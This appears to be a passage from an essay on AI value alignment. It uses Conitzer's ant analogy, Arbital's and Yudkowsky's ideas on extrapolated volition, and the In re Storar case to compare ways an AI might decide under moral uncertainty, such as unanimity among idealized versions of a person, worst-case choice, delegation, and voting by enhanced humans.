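Restricting the AI to recognizable actions helps a little more. Ants can recognize that something is leading one of them away from the colony, even if they don't know why, but an antifungal is too far beyond anything they know. Conitzer also doubts that this restriction would prevent abuse. For example, humans might lead ants toward anteaters, planning to kill the anteaters at the last moment. The ants would recognize each step but not the whole scheme, as with the contract whose clauses each looked harmless.

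Keeping the ants' central concepts untouched lets the humans do far more about disease. They fill Mars and other planets with laboratories for defending the ants, but no human may alter an Ant Hill, because it is sacred. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills. He adds that a protected concept may not correspond to anything real. For example, people may care what happens to ghosts, and an AI that knows there are no ghosts is then in a difficult position. Nadia could ask the AI never to touch homes or promises, but she would be choosing without knowing what else that would rule out.

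Only the council tries to answer the question about Z. It gave up long ago on asking the ants directly, and now interprets their behavior using theories that its own members disagree about. Conitzer doubts that the council's question is meaningful, because ants that could comprehend space travel or quantum physics would have to be different from actual ants. The council might decide to maximize the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then it would be acting mostly on its own view of what is good for ants.

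In 1981 New York's highest court faced a similar question about a human being. John Storar, who had been profoundly intellectually disabled all his life, was dying of cancer, and his mother wanted to stop the blood transfusions that kept him alive. The court thought it unrealistic to ask what he would want if he were competent, and cited an expert who had compared this to asking whether it would be winter if it snowed all summer. As Casebriefs' *In re Storar* explains, the court ruled that a guardian could not withhold lifesaving treatment. In a companion case it let a guardian do so because that patient had once been competent and had made his wishes known. For Storar, the judges chose treatment as the default, based on the law rather than on anything he wanted.

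The ant stories are only an analogy. Readers know what an antifungal would do for the ants, but nobody knows what Z is like. Conitzer also excludes enhancement as a way of closing the gap. His "no cyborgs and no biohacking" assumption is that people and ants stay physically much as they are, and that the AI enhances them only by being a tool they can communicate with. His pessimism therefore doesn't extend to people who choose enhancement.

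Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers have a less extreme AI in mind, perhaps one only somewhat more intelligent than the best human minds, so that people could still weigh in on its decisions with a lot of effort and help. He isn't sure how anyone could be confident of that, since quantum physics already seems close to the limit of what people can comprehend. He finds it more realistic that an AI could be vastly superior to people in some respects, and therefore dangerous, but understand the world less well than they do in others. Or it might understand physics and neuroscience far better than we do but not know what it is like to be human, and so lack something that Nadia has. Methods that fail for the ants might work well for these systems. He also allows that people might settle for some of the arrangements in the memoirs, provided they admit what they are giving up.

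*Moral realism* is the view that there are facts about right and wrong. If it is true, Conitzer thinks, people may feel more comfortable leaving decisions to a superintelligence, because it is more likely than they are to find those facts. But suppose the right thing to do were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of a particular kind of lizard. People who care about their own survival might not want an AI to do this.

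### Acting only on shared verdicts

A cautious AI could act only on verdicts that every admissible extension shares. Suppose the eight enhanced versions of Nadia consider three ways to protect the village. All eight accept option A, a higher flood wall. Five accept option B, the resettlement plan with property Z. None accepts option C, which would get the villagers to leave by lying to them about Z. The AI approves A, rejects C, and reaches no verdict on B, although B would have won a majority vote.

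Philosophers have proposed a similar treatment of vague words, called supervaluationism. On this view, a man is definitely bald if he counts as bald wherever one could reasonably draw the line. The rule also fixes one fault of majority voting, because adding versions that repeat existing answers, such as extra kinds of sympathy, can't change its result.

Adding versions that give new answers affects the verdict, so somebody has to decide which versions are admissible. The complete rules that fit Nadia's record never all agree about Z, so admitting them all would leave the AI without a verdict. A smaller set gives more verdicts. If each version independently has a 90% chance of accepting a plan, eight versions all accept it about 43% of the time, and fifty do so about 0.5% of the time. A designer can therefore get more approvals by consulting fewer versions. A single strange version can also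 block everything, but excluding her is risky because she may be the only one who has understood Z.

Arbital gives similar advice for people whose extrapolated volitions do not cohere. If almost everyone would want protection from an AI that turns people into paperclips but they would want different pizza toppings, the AI being designed should protect them from the paperclip maker and leave the toppings alone. If they seem to agree on nothing, the designers have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate and should rethink it. This advice is about disagreement between people, so applying it to several versions of one person is an inference.

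Leaving the toppings alone does almost no harm, because people will go on choosing their own. But if the village's river has a 10% chance of flooding each year, waiting five years for the eight Nadias to agree means accepting about a 41% chance of a flood. Arbital notes that an AI can be unhelpful by holding back too much. Someone might prefer onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI that refused to help this person until the preferences were consistent would be less helpful than one that let the person choose and made sure the pizza wasn't poisoned. Similarly, the AI could start on the flood wall while B remains undecided.

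Doing nothing may also have properties that Nadia can't understand. Before the AI rejects the move because of Z, it should check whether leaving the village in place also has Z. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) proposes that an AI uncertain whether its plan is permissible should choose a robustly permissible option or ask humans for help. The paper allows inaction as the default only "in cases where this is safe".

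If the versions don't unanimously approve or reject any option, the AI could ask each of them to compare the options instead. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* develops a theory of choice for people who cannot rank all their options. Its "inertia assumption" is that a person accepts an alternative only if she prefers it to the status quo. All eight Nadias might prefer the plan to a flooded village, even though three of them think it unkind. The AI could then carry out the plan without their agreeing on whether it is kind. If even one version preferred to let the village flood, the AI would not go ahead.

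Inertia also favors whoever sets the status quo. If builders have already emptied half the village, someone could argue that finishing the move is now the status quo and that stopping needs all eight votes.

Another approach is to judge each option by the version of Nadia who likes it least. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that does something like this when it is unsure how the world works. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and takes the most probable ones until together they cover a fixed fraction β of the total. It then follows the policy π with the best worst case among those models:

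$$\max_\pi \min_{\nu} V^\pi_\nu$$

Here $V^\pi_\nu$ is the return the agent expects from policy π if model ν is correct. Sometimes the agent lets a mentor, who may be a human, choose its action instead. If the versions of Nadia took the place of the models, and the lowest scores were −40 for the resettlement plan and −60 for leaving the village alone, the AI would resettle the villagers even though the versions disagree. But the agent's probabilities are about which model of the world is correct, which its observations can help determine, whereas no observation shows which version of Nadia is correct about Z. The scores also depend partly on how strongly the designer made each version feel. A human mentor could choose for the AI, but would understand Z no better than Nadia does.

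Moral realism would weaken the case for requiring unanimity, because a majority of five to three could be evidence for the plan, and an AI following the rule would ignore it. If there is no fact about Z, the AI loses no evidence by ignoring the majority, although the delay may still harm the villagers.

### Letting Nadia choose who decides

Nadia cannot judge Z, but she can judge people and procedures. The AI could ask whom she would trust to decide about the plan. The candidates could include her sister, a committee of villagers, an enhanced version of herself, or the AI itself. Her frozen disposition probably includes an answer and what would change it. For example, she might stop trusting her sister to decide if she learned that her sister owns the land on the hill.

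This differs from asking the AI whether Z is unkind and recording its answer as Nadia's. If Nadia names her sister, and her sister rejects the plan, the AI has learned whose decision Nadia would accept, but not whether Nadia would have rejected the plan herself. Similarly, a patient who appoints her brother to make medical decisions gives him authority without assuming he can tell what she would have chosen. Nadia could even trust an enhanced version of herself as she would trust a wise stranger, whether or not the enhancement preserved her disposition. Unlike Storar, she can say now whom she trusts, and in this respect she is more like the patient in the companion case.

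People can agree on a method even when they disagree about the answer. Arbital gives the example of two scientists whose figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million. Neither wants an AI that believes the other's figure or a number in between. But both could accept an AI that works out the mass using probability theory and a preference for simple hypotheses, especially if it has not yet produced a figure. For the same reason, Nadia should choose her delegate before anyone knows what the delegate thinks of the plan, since otherwise she may choose the delegate for that opinion.

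The electron does have a mass, though, and the scientists trust the method because it tends to find such facts. If moral realism is true, Nadia has a similar reason to choose a delegate who has often noticed a wrong before others did, even if she doesn't much like their outlook. If it is false, she might care more about whether the delegate loves the people she loves, or whether the villagers get a fair hearing. Either way, she has no track record on Z to go by.

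She doesn't need to understand everything about a procedure to consent to it. Patients agree to operations without knowing how the anesthetic works. But a patient knows what it would mean to die or to wake up in pain, whereas Nadia can't know what she would be risking if Z were terrible. At a minimum, she should know who will decide, what they may decide, who can overrule them, and that she may never understand their reasons. (This minimum is a suggestion, not an established standard.)

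To check whether her consent is more than a guess about the result, the AI could ask her to suppose that her sister, the delegate, approves the plan, and on another occasion that her sister rejects it. If she accepts her sister's authority only in the first case, she has not delegated the decision. She can also set limits in her own terms, such as forbidding any lie to the villagers or any change that nobody could undo within ten years. She might state in advance what she would prefer under different ontologies that the AI could turn out to have, but only those that someone can describe to her. The authority she can reasonably hand over is narrower when she understands less of the procedure.

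Yudkowsky considered delegating a single yes-or-no decision to a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the outcome of the extrapolation before the AI acted on it. He thought programmers should be free to stop the AI but not to steer it. In the version on Arbital, the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that nothing else about the outcome gets out.

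A judge might reject something good. Yudkowsky points out that Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. The judge might also see nothing wrong with an outcome that is terrible because of Z.

Nadia should also say what the AI is to do if her delegate can't decide before the rains, because a delegate who keeps asking for more time is in effect choosing to leave the villagers on the flood plain. Yudkowsky writes that until the AI begins to act, someone can always say no and leave humanity "no worse off than before". That may be true of a project nobody has started, but a village on a flood plain can end up worse off while the delegate waits.

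### Leaving the decision to living people

The AI could also leave the decision about Z to living people and let them choose whether to be enhanced. Nadia or any of the villagers could undergo the changes that a designer would otherwise have made to a model, and then vote on the plan.

Whether enhancement preserves or replaces a disposition matters less here. If Nadia herself chooses enhancement and comes out with new standards, a living person holds those standards and will have to live with the result. The change is no reason to deny that person a say, just as a man doesn't lose his vote because becoming a father changed his priorities.

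Yudkowsky hoped for something like this eventually. He saw CEV as a way to give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", until people's decisions were close enough to what they would want on reflection that they could vote directly. He guessed that in the meantime the AI would hurt people by arguing with them, or even by showing them its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies. He also thought there was probably no single moral theory for everyone to discover, so people would have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision".

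But waiting for living people defeats much of the purpose of freezing. Like Bob with his conspiracy theories, volunteers may change in whatever direction the AI pushes them. The AI may choose which enhancements to offer, describe their effects and decide whom to approach first. Waiting has risks even if the AI does nothing. Arbital suggests that people might accidentally bliss themselves out within a thousand years while trying to modify their own brains.

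The AI can keep some of the protection by consulting Nadia's frozen disposition about the process instead of the plan. She has no verdict on Z, but she has views on whether anyone may hide side effects from volunteers, pay poor people to take part or enhance children. But these views would not rule out a form of influence she can't understand.

Someone also has to decide whose votes count. Suppose 100 of the village's 1,000 adults choose enhancement. Of these, 80 vote against the plan, while 600 of the other 900 adults vote for it. The plan wins by 620 to 380, although most of the people who understand Z oppose it. Counting only the 100 enhanced votes would let a small group govern the rest, and people who volunteer for enhancement may already have differed from the others.

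If moral realism is true, the hundred may know something the others need to hear, and more time improves people's chances of getting the answer right. They could still vote for something wrong, so their authority to decide would have to rest on something other than being correct. If realism is false, the vote may partly create the answer instead of discovering it, so it matters even more that nobody has manipulated the voters.

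Yudkowsky observed that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." If developing a safe enhancement takes twenty years and the yearly chance of a flood is still 10%, the chance that the village will flood first is about 88%. In the meantime, the AI could take steps that the villagers understand and can reverse, such as moving everyone to higher ground during the rainy season. Somebody would also have to set a date for the AI to stop waiting. Nadia can help choose it, because the choice depends partly on how much flood risk is acceptable, which she understands.
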